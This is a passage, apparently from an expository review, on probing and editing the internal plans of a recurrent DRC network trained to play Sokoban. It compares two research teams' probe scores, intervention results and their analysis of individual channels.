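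A complete set of labels forms a map of arrows that doesn't show when each move happens. If the agent will cross a square twice, the map shows only the next crossing. Recovering the sequence of moves requires following the arrows from the agent or a box. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its moves as an ordered list. They trained probes, each with 10,240 weights, on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the raw board, so the network does not seem to store its plan as an ordered list, at least in a form a linear probe can decode.

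### What the probes scored

Bush and colleagues' smallest probes, the 1×1 probes, take one position of the cell state as input and have 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Their 3×3 probes also take in the eight neighbouring positions and have 1,440 weights. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on the state after the last tick of each move, and repeated the training with five random starts.

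The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, and the test data from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels. The training episodes contained about 106,600 moves, or nearly seven million labelled squares, so a probe with 160 weights had little chance of memorising them. The team also trained baseline probes of both sizes on the raw observation, the picture of the board before the network processes it.

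Accuracy is a poor measure here because most squares are labeled "never". Suppose 58 of the 64 squares are labeled "never" and the other six cover all four directions. A probe that always predicts "never" would be 91% accurate without identifying any part of the plan.

The F1 score corrects for this. For a given class, precision is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are right, and recall is the share of squares in that class that it finds. F1 combines them:

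$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the class "never", the lazy probe has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. For each of the four directions its F1 is 0. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones:

$$\frac{0.95 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.19$$

Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues publish for their network gives these values of macro F1:

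| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The 1×1 baseline does hardly better than the lazy probe. Its only input is whether a square holds a wall, a box, the agent and so on. It predicts "right" for some squares, and 27% of those predictions are correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. These are probably squares with an unplaced box, which the agent has to push in some direction.

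Enlarging the probe's input from one position to a 3×3 patch roughly doubles the baseline's score, because the neighbouring squares show where the walls are. The same change adds much less for probes on the cell state. The network therefore stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square's own position. If this information were spread across neighbouring positions, the 1×1 probes would do badly. Enlarging the patch to 5×5 or 7×7 brings little further improvement.

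Bush and colleagues call the gain from larger probes minimal, which is fair for box directions at layer 2 (0.93 to 0.95) but less so for agent directions at layer 1 (0.80 to 0.88). Some of that gain may come from channels that are misaligned with the board. Taufeeque and colleagues occasionally found features displaced by one square in their network, which a 3×3 probe could correct for.

The hidden state encodes directions as well as locations. When Bush and colleagues replaced the directional labels with simpler ones, which recorded only whether the agent would later visit a square or push a box off it, scores rose only mildly. If the hidden state had encoded only the squares along a route, scores would have been much higher on the simpler labels than on the directional ones.

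The baseline shows that a linear probe cannot work out routes from the picture of the board. But even an untrained convolutional network mixes information from nearby squares, which might help a probe, so a probe on an untrained DRC would be a stricter comparison. Local mixing alone is still unlikely to produce a score of 0.93, since the direction of a push often depends on walls and targets several squares away.

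### Hard levels and distant moves

Many unfiltered levels are easy, and in those the obvious route for a box is usually the right one. A probe could score well on them even if the network encoded only the direction of the nearest target. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained and tested their probes on the hard levels, which they say an agent cannot solve greedily. Their probes took the cell state and output of all three layers as input, 192 numbers per square. The researchers excluded the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then.

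F1 was 86.4 out of 100 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. These scores are not directly comparable with those above, because the team computed a single F1 from the pooled answers for all classes instead of averaging a separate F1 for each class. The levels, network, inputs and agent label also differed.

Both teams predicted the boxes' future moves more accurately than the agent's. In the plans Bush and colleagues decoded, the overall shape of the agent's route was usually right, and most of its errors were in the walking between pushes. They suspect that the network plans the box routes first and then fills in the agent's moves where it needs them. Another, simpler reason is that the agent can often take several equally short routes from one box to the next, and nothing forces the network to settle on one early.

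Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical unfiltered level takes fewer than 50 steps to solve. The probe predicts where and in which direction a box will move, but not when. The 90% figure covers only pushes that took place, so predictions of pushes that never happened do not lower it. The probe's F1 score does count those false predictions, and at 86.4 there cannot be very many.

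Probes can decode a plan even from a network that keeps no memory between moves. The same team trained box-direction probes on DRC(1,1) and on their ResNet, using medium levels, and got F1 scores of 72.3 and 84.5. The ResNet has no memory between moves, yet its probe also predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The DRC(1,1) probe predicted distant pushes less accurately than the DRC(3,3) probe, as expected, since DRC(1,1) does poorly on levels with long solutions.

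### Watching a plan form

A probe reads the network's state at a single tick, so researchers can apply it at every tick and see the arrows change. Bush and colleagues made their agent take five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks before its first move. At each tick, they used their 1×1 probes to predict what the agent would later do. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and in all three layers. In slides for a conference talk, they give this as the reason the agent benefits from thinking time.

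Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in F1 in their network. They also measured the plan's length by following the unbroken chain of arrows from each box. These chains grew longer over the thinking steps, so the network was extending its routes as well as correcting them.

The order in which the arrows appear suggests how the network builds a route. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the plans are easy to see and drew the box-direction arrows after each tick or step. In some levels, a chain started at a box and extended towards a target. In others, it started at the target and extended backwards, and in one case it reached the box between the first and fifth ticks. Sometimes two chains, one from each end, met in the middle. The network often extended several routes during the same tick. A convolutional network can easily do this because it applies its weights to every square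 at once, whereas a standard search program expands one position at a time.

The team compares this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, in which a program works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. This is a good description of how the arrows grow. But the paper shows five examples of each pattern, all from levels the researchers made by hand, and doesn't report how often each pattern occurs in ordinary play. Growth from both ends also doesn't show that the network compares routes.

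The best evidence that the growing path matters for the agent's choices comes from another set of levels, where a box sits at the entrance to a corridor. As in the Cutoff levels, pushing this box straight onto the nearby target blocks the way to a second box. The researchers varied the corridor's length, with 80 levels for each length, and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

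| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Every four extra squares required another thinking step, which is three ticks. If the network was extending a path down the corridor, it covered a little over one square per tick.

The probes showed such a path in the examples with 14-square corridors. At first, the decoded plan had the agent push the nearby box onto the target. Meanwhile, a chain of agent-direction arrows grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the chain reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent now pushed the first box aside. The chain was a route the agent later walked, although a rule-following agent could also solve these levels if a mark spread along the corridor.

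### Plans that change

Some decoded plans changed because the first version could not work. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the arrows after the first tick showed a box going down a corridor to the central target, the shortest route. A box in that corridor would have blocked the agent from reaching both the square it needed for the next push and another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to show a longer route that avoided the corridor.

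Other plans changed because two boxes had routes to the same target. In one level, the arrows for both the upper-left and lower-left boxes led to the leftmost target for the first three ticks, although the upper-left box could reach no other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's arrows switched to a target at the top right, while the upper-left box's arrows stayed the same. If the network had given the leftmost target to whichever box was easier to route, it could have picked the wrong one.

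In five levels, the researchers also added a wall after the first step to block the route already decoded. The decoded arrows switched to a new route in all five. In one level, a box initially had only to go straight down to its target, and after the wall was added, its decoded route went right, down, left and then up.

They then did the reverse, removing a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the shorter route in three levels and stayed on the longer one in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. A network that repaired broken routes without comparing working ones would respond to every new wall but miss some of the openings, because an opening leaves the existing route usable. The results only hint at this explanation, since there were just five levels of each kind.

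Bush and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The network at least discards many routes that will not work, including some where the problem lies well beyond the next push. The arrows alone make it hard to tell whether it does this by predicting what would happen or because arrows fade where they conflict with the walls or with each other.

### Plans during pacing

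The agent's habit of walking in loops offers a test of plan formation during ordinary play, since nobody forces it to wait. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps inside loops with steps outside them, taken from other episodes at the same point in the level. These are their results on the hard levels, using the box-direction probe:

| | In a loop | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51.13 | 68.13 |
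| Rise in F1 per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The two rises each have a margin of error of 0.15, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. On medium levels, the plan also improved faster inside loops, by 1.40 points per step compared with 0.84 otherwise.

The first row matters most for explaining why the agent paces. Loops tend to begin when the plan is poor, which is when extra time would help most. But the same pattern would appear if the agent wandered because it had no clear plan.

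The faster improvement during loops is weak evidence that the network plans differently there, because a poor plan has more room to improve. F1 is about 49 points below a perfect score at the start of a loop, compared with 32 points at the matched steps. A rise of 0.96 points closes 2.0% of the first gap, and a rise of 0.60 points closes 1.9% of the second, so the network closes about the same share of the gap whether or not the agent is pacing. Walking in a loop gives the network more steps before the agent's next push, but there is little sign that it uses those steps differently.

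### When the plan appears in training

If the network benefits from thinking time by using the plan that probes decode, the plan and the benefit should develop together. Bush and colleagues tested this on the 50 copies of their agent saved early in training. They trained new probes for each copy, because the labels depend on how that copy plays, and compared the probes' macro F1 with the share of medium levels that the copy solved only with thinking steps. They report a strong positive correlation, and copies with low probe scores gained little from thinking steps.

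A correlation like this is weak evidence by itself. Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so many unrelated skills would rise together. The 50 points also come from one training run, so they are much less informative than points from 50 separately trained networks would be. Finally, an agent early in training plays erratically, which may make its future moves harder to predict whatever its hidden state contains.

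Copies whose plans improved more during thinking time, measured by the rise in F1 from the first to the fifteenth tick, also tended to solve more extra levels. This connects the benefit of extra time to what happens in the network during that time, which the overall probe score cannot do. It still doesn't show which causes which, and the evidence comes from the same training run.

### What the labels leave open

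Every score in this section measures agreement with what the agent later did, so F1 measures how settled a plan is and only indirectly how good it is. F1 would also rise if an agent became increasingly committed to a push that made the level unsolvable. The claim that plans *improve* with thinking time therefore also depends on the behavioural result that the agent solves more levels when it has that time.

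The same feature of the labels can make a probe look worse than it is. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate, the box probe first predicts that the fourth box will go down and then right, but the agent later moves it another way. The early predictions count as errors, though they may have accurately reflected a plan that the network later replaced. A low F1 at the start of a level could therefore mean that the network has no plan yet, or that it has one it will later drop.

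A larger problem is that a probe can read information that the network does not use. Taufeeque and colleagues make this point, following earlier work by Kenneth Li and others. A network can contain a record of its future moves that plays no part in choosing them. In the DRC, such a record could serve the critic. The critic's estimate depends on how many steps remain, and a map of the squares the agent will cross would help to count them. Training could produce this map for the critic while the agent chose its moves by some other means. The probes would then give the same scores, but changing the arrows would not affect where the agent went.

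## Changing behaviour by editing the plan

To test whether the decoded moves guide the agent's behaviour, Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. changed them inside the network and checked whether the behaviour changed to match.

Both teams found that editing a box's planned direction often changes where the agent pushes it. Editing the agent's own direction worked in up to 98.8% of levels for one team, but in at most 20.7% of cases for the other.

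### Turning a probe into an edit

A 1×1 probe uses a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, to compute its score for class k, which is called a logit. Bush and colleagues used the same weights to write to the cell state. To make a square look more like class k, they added the weights to the 32 numbers already there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The logit for class k then becomes

$$w_k^\top (g + w_k) = l_k + \|w_k\|^2,$$

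so it rises by the same amount whatever it was before. The logits of the other classes can change too, because their weights may overlap with $w_k$. The edit therefore pushes a square towards the chosen class but doesn't guarantee that the probe will predict it.

### Making the agent take the long way

Bush and colleagues tested their edits on two sets of hand-made levels. Every level has a short route and a long route, and without edits the agent takes the short one.

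- In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route.
- In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route.

The team designed 25 levels of each type and made eight rotated or reflected versions of each, which gave 200 levels per type.

In an Agent-Shortcut level, the researchers added the "never" vector for agent directions to every square on the short path at every step of the episode. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path, to indicate that the agent would step onto it, until the agent had done so. In a Box-Shortcut level, they used the box-direction vectors in the same way. They added the "never" vector to the short route, and they added the vector for the long route's direction to the box's starting square until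 the agent pushed the box off it.

An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Solving it the short way or failing to solve it counted as a failure. As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length as the trained ones. They edited one layer at a time and used five trained and five random probes. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the five:

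| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained vectors did better than random vectors in all six comparisons. The difference is clearest for box edits at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked, and smallest for box edits at layer 1.

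Random vectors worked surprisingly often in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Their results varied so much that, at every layer, at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. One likely reason they worked is that a large disturbance anywhere along the short path can make the agent avoid it, and the long path is the only other way to the boxes. If so, some of the trained vectors' success may also come from disruption. A stricter control would replace the "never" vector on the short path with a trained vector that has the wrong meaning, such as "left".

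The network also does not rely equally on all the information that probes can decode. The 1×1 probes for box directions had the same macro F1, 0.87, at layers 1 and 3, but edits succeeded in 56.2% of levels at layer 1 and 80.6% at layer 3. This may be because layer 3 feeds the policy directly, while later layers can overwrite an edit to layer 1.

The small standard deviations for the trained probes are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. The five probes were trained on the same data and scored almost identically, so they probably have nearly the same weights. The 200 levels of each type also come from only 25 designs.

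The agent followed the whole long route even though the directional edit marked only its first square. In several edited levels, the researchers decoded the agent's plan after four steps and found that the plan also followed the long route, including squares they had not edited. They take this as evidence that the agent behaved differently because it had formed a different plan. They are probably right, but the agent may already have been moving along the long route by the fourth step, so some of the new arrows in the decoded plan could just reflect its new position.

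### Changing the strength and the number of squares

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues multiplied the vectors by a strength α before adding them, and edited between zero and three squares of the long route. Success fell when α was too low, because the edit barely changed what the network represents, and when it was too high, probably because the edit produced activations unlike any that occurred in training. The researchers think the same reasons explain why editing more squares helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones.

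Bush and colleagues also tried leaving out the "never" vectors and adding only the direction vectors. This reduced success on both types of level, but much more on Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path differently from the boxes' routes, relying more on which squares to avoid.

There may be a simpler explanation. In a Box-Shortcut level, the directional edit changes the box's own square, which already holds the direction of the short route. The box can leave in only one direction, so the new arrow competes with the old one. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the edit puts an arrow on the first square of the long path and leaves the arrows on the short path unchanged. The map then shows both paths, and nothing in the edit steers the agent away from the shorter one. The "never" vectors would therefore matter more for the agent's path even if the network planned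 both kinds of route in the same way.

### Helping the agent avoid a trap

An edit could make the agent do worse partly by confusing it, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make it do better. They used the 200 Cutoff levels, where the agent needs thinking steps to avoid blocking a corridor with a nearby box.

The researchers tried three edits and repeated each one at every tick until the nearby box moved:

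- a box edit, which gave the nearby box a direction that would take it out of the way;
- an agent edit, which marked the target at the entrance as a square the agent would step onto on its way into the corridor;
- both edits together.

With these edits, the agent solved some of the levels without extra thinking time. The agent edit is more informative because it adds only a later step of the walk, and the network still has to adjust its box plan to match. The box edit practically specifies the agent's first push.

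A rule of thumb could explain the agent's behaviour in the Cutoff levels without planning. Under this rule, a mark spreads from the far box to the entrance and keeps other boxes out. When the researchers put an agent-direction arrow at the entrance, the agent behaved as it does after several thinking steps. If the network uses such a mark, it is probably this arrow, which represents a move the agent will make later. The network's state therefore holds future moves that guide earlier ones, as the stricter definitions of planning require. But the network need not have compared two plans, because a learned rule against pushing a box onto a square that the agent is about to walk through would be enough to produce this behaviour.

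The two single edits worked best at different layers. At layer 2, the agent edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so an agent arrow added at layer 3 comes too late to change the box's route. However, layer 3's output feeds back into layer 1 at the next tick, so an arrow added there could still reach the earlier layers. The results suggest that the layers divide the work in some way, but how is unclear.

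### The smallest edit that changes a logit

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to be able to change any step of a plan in ordinary hard levels. Adding a fixed vector is imprecise, because some squares need a large change and others need none. Instead, they chose a target value α for the logit and looked for the smallest change to the activations that would raise it to at least α.

For activations h and a probe vector p, the logit is h·p. Moving h at right angles to p changes the activations without changing the logit, so the smallest edit must move h in the direction of p. Writing it as h + cp and setting the new logit equal to α gives

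$$(h + cp)\cdot p = \alpha, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{\alpha - h\cdot p}{\|p\|^2}.$$

If the logit is already at least α, no change is needed. The full rule is therefore

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

Take a small example with p = (1, 2), h = (3, 1) and α = 30. The logit starts at 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so it has to rise by 25. The squared length of p is 1 + 4 = 5, and 25 divided by 5 is 5. The edit adds five copies of p:

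$$h' = (3, 1) + 5\,(1, 2) = (8, 11).$$

The new logit is 8 + 22 = 30, as required. Adding p only once would have given (4, 3) and a logit of 10.

Raising one logit can unintentionally raise others. For example, if a second class has the vector (1, 0), the edit raises its logit from 3 to 8. To prevent this, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the logits of the other classes to zero. In the example, that would give h' = (0, 15), with a logit of 30 for the target class and 0 for the second class.

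They searched for the most effective α for each probe and settled on 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. As in the other team's experiments, low values often had no effect, and high values could make the agent act at random. They say this method was necessary to see any causal effect on the hard levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that their tests are more rigorous than those of Bush and colleagues, whose levels they call toys. This is fair for the edits, which Bush and colleagues made only in hand-made levels, but not for the probe scores, which came from ordinary Boxoban levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent stood at the time, and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. This tests one arrow at a time in realistic positions, whereas Bush and colleagues' shortcut levels test whether a few arrows can redirect a whole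 route.

### What the edits did on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues report two scores for each probe. One is the average effect, which is the share of all edits that changed the agent's action as intended.

| Direction edited | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 49.3% (±2.0) | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Agent | 7.1% (±0.3) | 20.7% (±0.7) |

The best-case measure was introduced because the agent seemed to ignore edits that would lead to an obvious deadlock. For example, it would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to come away from the wall to reach its target. The measure covers edits to all three directions that the box was not already going to take, and counts a success if the agent follows at least one of them without causing such a deadlock. The average score uses 24,000 data points and the best-case score uses 8,000, which fits three edits for each position.

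The best-case score needs careful reading, because three attempts will raise almost any success rate. If each box edit succeeded 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 0.87.$$

The reported score is 82.5%. The same calculation for agent edits gives 19.8%, close to the reported 20.7%. So the rise from the average to the best case does not show that deadlocks caused the failures. A better test would compare how often edits succeed when the new direction would cause a deadlock with how often they succeed when it would not.

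Even the average score is good evidence that box directions guide the agent. The agent followed about half of the edits, although these were ordinary hard levels, where most changes to a working plan make it worse. If the box directions had affected only the critic, editing them might have disrupted the agent's play, but it would hardly have made the agent push boxes in the chosen directions so often.

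### Why the agent scores differ

The two teams used different networks and tested agent directions in very different ways:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | hand-made, with two usable paths | hard Boxoban levels |
| Agent label | direction of the move onto a square | direction of the move off a square |
| Squares edited | the whole short path and the start of the long one | the agent's current square |
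| Activations edited | cell state of one layer | cell state and output of all three layers |
| Success | solving the level by the long path | taking an action that matches the edit |
| Score | 90.1% to 98.8% | 7.1% on average, 20.7% in the best case |

One explanation comes from Taufeeque and colleagues themselves, who conclude from experiments in small test levels that the agent follows box directions when it has them and agent directions otherwise. In a later paper, they edited individual channels of the same network and again got a lower score for the agent channels than for the box channels. They explain that the score included steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent channels do not affect its behaviour.

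This explanation fits the shortcut levels well. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent chooses its path before it reaches any box, so no box arrow competes with the edit. If the later explanation also applies to the probes, it would probably explain only part of the low score on the hard levels. If agent edits worked 98.8% of the time when the agent was walking and never when it was pushing, the agent would have to be pushing a box on 79% of the tested steps for the score to fall to 20.7%. That seems too high, because the agent must often walk around a box to push it another way, or cross the board to reach the next one.

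The other likely reasons are inferences from the two set-ups. The number of edited squares probably matters most. Bush and colleagues found some evidence for this when their own agent edits became much less successful after they stopped marking the short path "never". An edit to the agent's current square is similar to this weaker version, because it leaves the old path in place on all the squares ahead.

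The labels also differ in where an edit places the new arrow, which is the square ahead of the agent for move-onto labels and the square where the agent stands for move-off labels. Bush and colleagues found that 1×1 probes predicted move-onto labels somewhat more accurately than move-off labels in their network. If the other team's network also stores the agent's path in move-onto form, the move-off vectors would be less accurate for editing it. Nobody seems to have tested both labels by editing the same network.

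Finally, the two studies measured success differently. Bush and colleagues required the agent to finish the level, but they had designed each level so that the long path would work. Taufeeque and colleagues required only a change of action, but on a hard level the three other directions may lead into a wall, towards the wrong box or back the way the agent came. Many such edits might therefore fail even if agent directions normally guide the agent's moves.

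The low score is also partly due to using a probe to make the edits. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels directly, the agent score rose to 53.2%, although they used different levels. Together, these results suggest that agent directions guide the agent when it walks between boxes, but that changing one of them through a probe is a weak way to show this.

### When the editing stops

Bush and colleagues kept marking the short route "never" until the end of each episode, so their results don't show whether the agent would have stayed on the long route if the edits had stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing and found that, in most cases, the network replaced a poor plan with a better one and followed it.

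In their example, a nearly empty level, they used the box-direction probe to lay out a roundabout route. The agent followed it for the four steps on which they edited the network. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent found a shorter route and switched to it.

An edit can last longer if the agent has no better plan to return to. In the level where the unedited agent wavered between two equally good paths, the researchers added agent-direction arrows for the right-hand path on the first step only, and the agent followed that path to the end. The same kind of edit worked for the left-hand path and removed the wasted steps. Editing agent directions again had a strong effect when there were two usable paths and the arrows marked one of them.

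So the network keeps working on its plan as the agent moves, rather than just carrying out a stored route, and it can recover when somebody changes part of the plan. This would be useful in ordinary play, where early plans often contain mistakes. It also fits the way decoded routes changed when researchers added walls.

The recovery alone does not show that the network compares the two routes and chooses the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another explanation. They edited only the current square of the box or agent, so the rest of the state still held information that contradicted the new direction. Once the editing stopped, the arrows of the old plan could have taken over again. They think the same conflict may explain why the agent resisted obvious deadlocks. The agent's apparent foresight about a box stuck against a wall may partly be the influence of old arrows on the neighbouring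 squares.

The network could also rebuild the plan from the board without comparing routes. It receives the encoded board at every tick, and the process that produced the original route is still running. If that process tends to produce short routes, it will replace a longer route once researchers stop holding the longer one in place. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe weights that could contribute to this process by extending routes and letting stronger ones suppress weaker ones.

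Bush and colleagues removed a wall from five levels, which comes closer to testing whether the network selects a better plan. The network kept its longer route in two of the five, which hints that a complete plan is harder to change than a single edited arrow.

Researchers could test this by writing a complete but inefficient route into the network's state, removing the old arrows from every square and layer, and then making no further edits. If the agent stayed on the inefficient route, leftover arrows would probably explain most of the recovery seen so far. If it returned to the shorter route, the network must have found that route again from the board, though it might have done so without comparing the two plans.

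## How the weights build and choose a plan

Editing the plan shows that it guides the agent, but not how the network produces it. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of the DRC(3,3) they had trained earlier. They identified channels that hold planned moves, and kernels that lengthen a route, stop it, remove part of it or favour it over another. They presented the results in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

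Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call their account partial, and their claims became narrower over time. In the subtitle of an earlier version of the paper, *Interpreting learned search* (2025), they claimed a transition model and a value function. In the published abstract, they claim only part of a transition model and don't mention a value function.

### An inventory of 96 channels

Each of the three layers outputs 32 channels, which makes 96 maps of the board. The researchers inspected every map, guessed what it marked, and sorted the channels into seven groups:

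| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | squares from which a box will be pushed in one direction |
| Agent-movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | the agent's next move, on the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the agent's next move, on every square |
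| Entity | 8 | mostly targets, in some cases boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | unclear |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. A path channel that is active on a square marks a move *off* that square. Some path channels mark moves with negative values instead of positive ones, so "active" here means strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the channel. Of the box-movement channels, three are for up, six for down, five for left and six for right.

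Labels assigned by eye can be wrong, so the team checked them with linear regression. They predicted each channel's activations from 17 features. Five described the present board: the agent, floor, empty targets, and boxes on and off targets. The other twelve described future box moves, future agent moves and the next action, in each of the four directions. Taufeeque and colleagues report these average correlations between predicted and actual activations:

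| Group | All 17 features | Present board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 66% | 21% |
| Agent-movement and next action | 51% | 13% |
| Combined path | 48% | 23% |
| Entity | 77% | 71% |
| Unlabelled | 40% | 16% |

Box-movement channels follow future pushes much more closely than anything already visible on the board. Entity channels do the opposite, as expected of channels that mark targets. (The paper's text says that the present board alone gave correlations below 20% for all channels, which these averages contradict.)

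The unlabelled channels fit almost as well as the combined ones, and they also track the future more than the present. The distinction between the two groups therefore seems partly a matter of judgement, and more than 59 channels may hold some of the plan.

### How two boxes can use the same square

The network has separate channels for near and distant moves, so it can represent one box leaving a square to the right and another later leaving the same square downwards. A single map of arrows could not show both moves. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term and mark pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The short-term channels cover about the next ten steps.

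The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a channel is more active on a square where its move will happen than on one where it won't. The short-term box channels had AUCs above 95% for pushes in the next ten steps, and the long-term box channels had about the same AUC for later pushes.

Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. Well before the first push, a long-term down channel is active on that square and sends a signal to a short-term down channel. The short-term right channel blocks this signal through the gate j, which sets how much new content enters the cell state. A large negative input drives j towards 0, so almost nothing enters. The short-term down channel therefore stays inactive, even though the long-term channel is already raising its output gate.

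Once the first box has moved right, the right arrow disappears, j rises, and the down move appears in the short-term channel. After each move, the encoder kernels respond to the agent and boxes in their new positions with the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the arrow that the agent or box has just followed.

The team averaged activations over many squares where two such moves happened. The long-term channels for down, left and right became less active after the earlier move. The long-term up channel did not, and according to the team's notes, it stays active after the short-term up channel takes over.

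### Erasing the channels' memory

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should reduce the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored state of a group of channels with the values the network computed from a blank state and the previous observation alone. The channels could still contribute to the current calculation, but they lost everything carried over from earlier moves.

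| Channels affected | Number | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

These drops are probably relative to the original score, because the paper describes a network that solves nothing as having dropped by 100%. If so, the agent's usual 76.6% on medium levels fell to about 32%, 45% and 69%.

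The random subset controls for the number of channels, since erasing 59 would normally do more damage than erasing 37. With 37 channels in each group, erasing the memory of path channels reduced the solve rate about four times as much as erasing the memory of the other group. The test also gives the network an unusual mixture of old and newly computed state, which may do some damage by itself. But this happens with both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

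The 10.5% drop is still large enough to matter. More than half of the other 37 channels are unlabelled, and some may carry unidentified information from move to move.

### From a box's route to the agent's next move

The network must turn a box's route into moves for the agent. In one case the researchers examined, a kernel copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel and shifts it one square up, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which add the walk from the agent to the box. This supports Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the network plans the boxes' routes first, then fills in the agent's moves.

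The four grid next-action channels pick out the move on the agent's current square, partly by subtracting box-movement channels from agent-movement channels. Moves in other directions suppress each other. By the second of the three ticks, the channel for the next move is strongly active on that square. The network then copies each grid channel's highest value on the board to every square of the matching pooled next-action channel. The final layers read the agent's move from the four pooled channels.

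Taufeeque and colleagues tested these roles by editing channels on 10,000 moves in Boxoban levels, either scaling the activations or adding a constant to them. They counted an edit as a success if it made the agent take an alternative move they were aiming for. For comparison, the last column gives the best-case scores they reported earlier for edits made with probes.

| Channels edited | Channel edits | Probe edits |
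|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% (±0.2) | |
| Grid next action | 98.9% (±0.4) | |
| Box- and agent-movement | 88.1% (±1.9) | |
| Box-movement | 86.3% (±2.1) | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Agent-movement | 53.2% (±2.1) | 20.7% (±0.7) |

The scores for the next-action channels confirm the last link between the plan and the move, but they provide little evidence about planning because these channels hold only one move. The box-movement score is more informative because it shows that changing a planned push usually changes what the agent does.

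Taufeeque and colleagues report that channel edits work better than probe edits, but they don't say why. One possible reason is that probes also draw on channels that predict the planned move without influencing it, so part of each probe edit has no effect. This could explain some of the gap for agent moves. For box moves, there may be little difference between the two methods. The gap is only 3.8 points, the margins of error overlap, and the probe edits were made on hard levels.

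### Starting routes at both ends

The encoder has no nonlinear step between its two convolutions, so the researchers could multiply its weights with those of each gate to get a single 9×9 kernel that applies directly to the picture of the board. The kernel covers four squares in every direction from its center.

In the first layer, the kernels for box-movement channels start pieces of a route near boxes, targets and the agent. For example, a box-right kernel activates squares to the right of a box, where the box could go, and squares to the left of a target, from which a box could arrive. One kernel in the paper starts routes only at the box and the agent.

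In hand-made levels, Bush and colleagues had seen decoded routes grow from both boxes and targets. The encoder kernels explain how both ends of a route can appear almost at once. They also let the network rebuild its plan after an edit, because they can restart pieces of a route around boxes and targets at every tick.

### Lengthening a route

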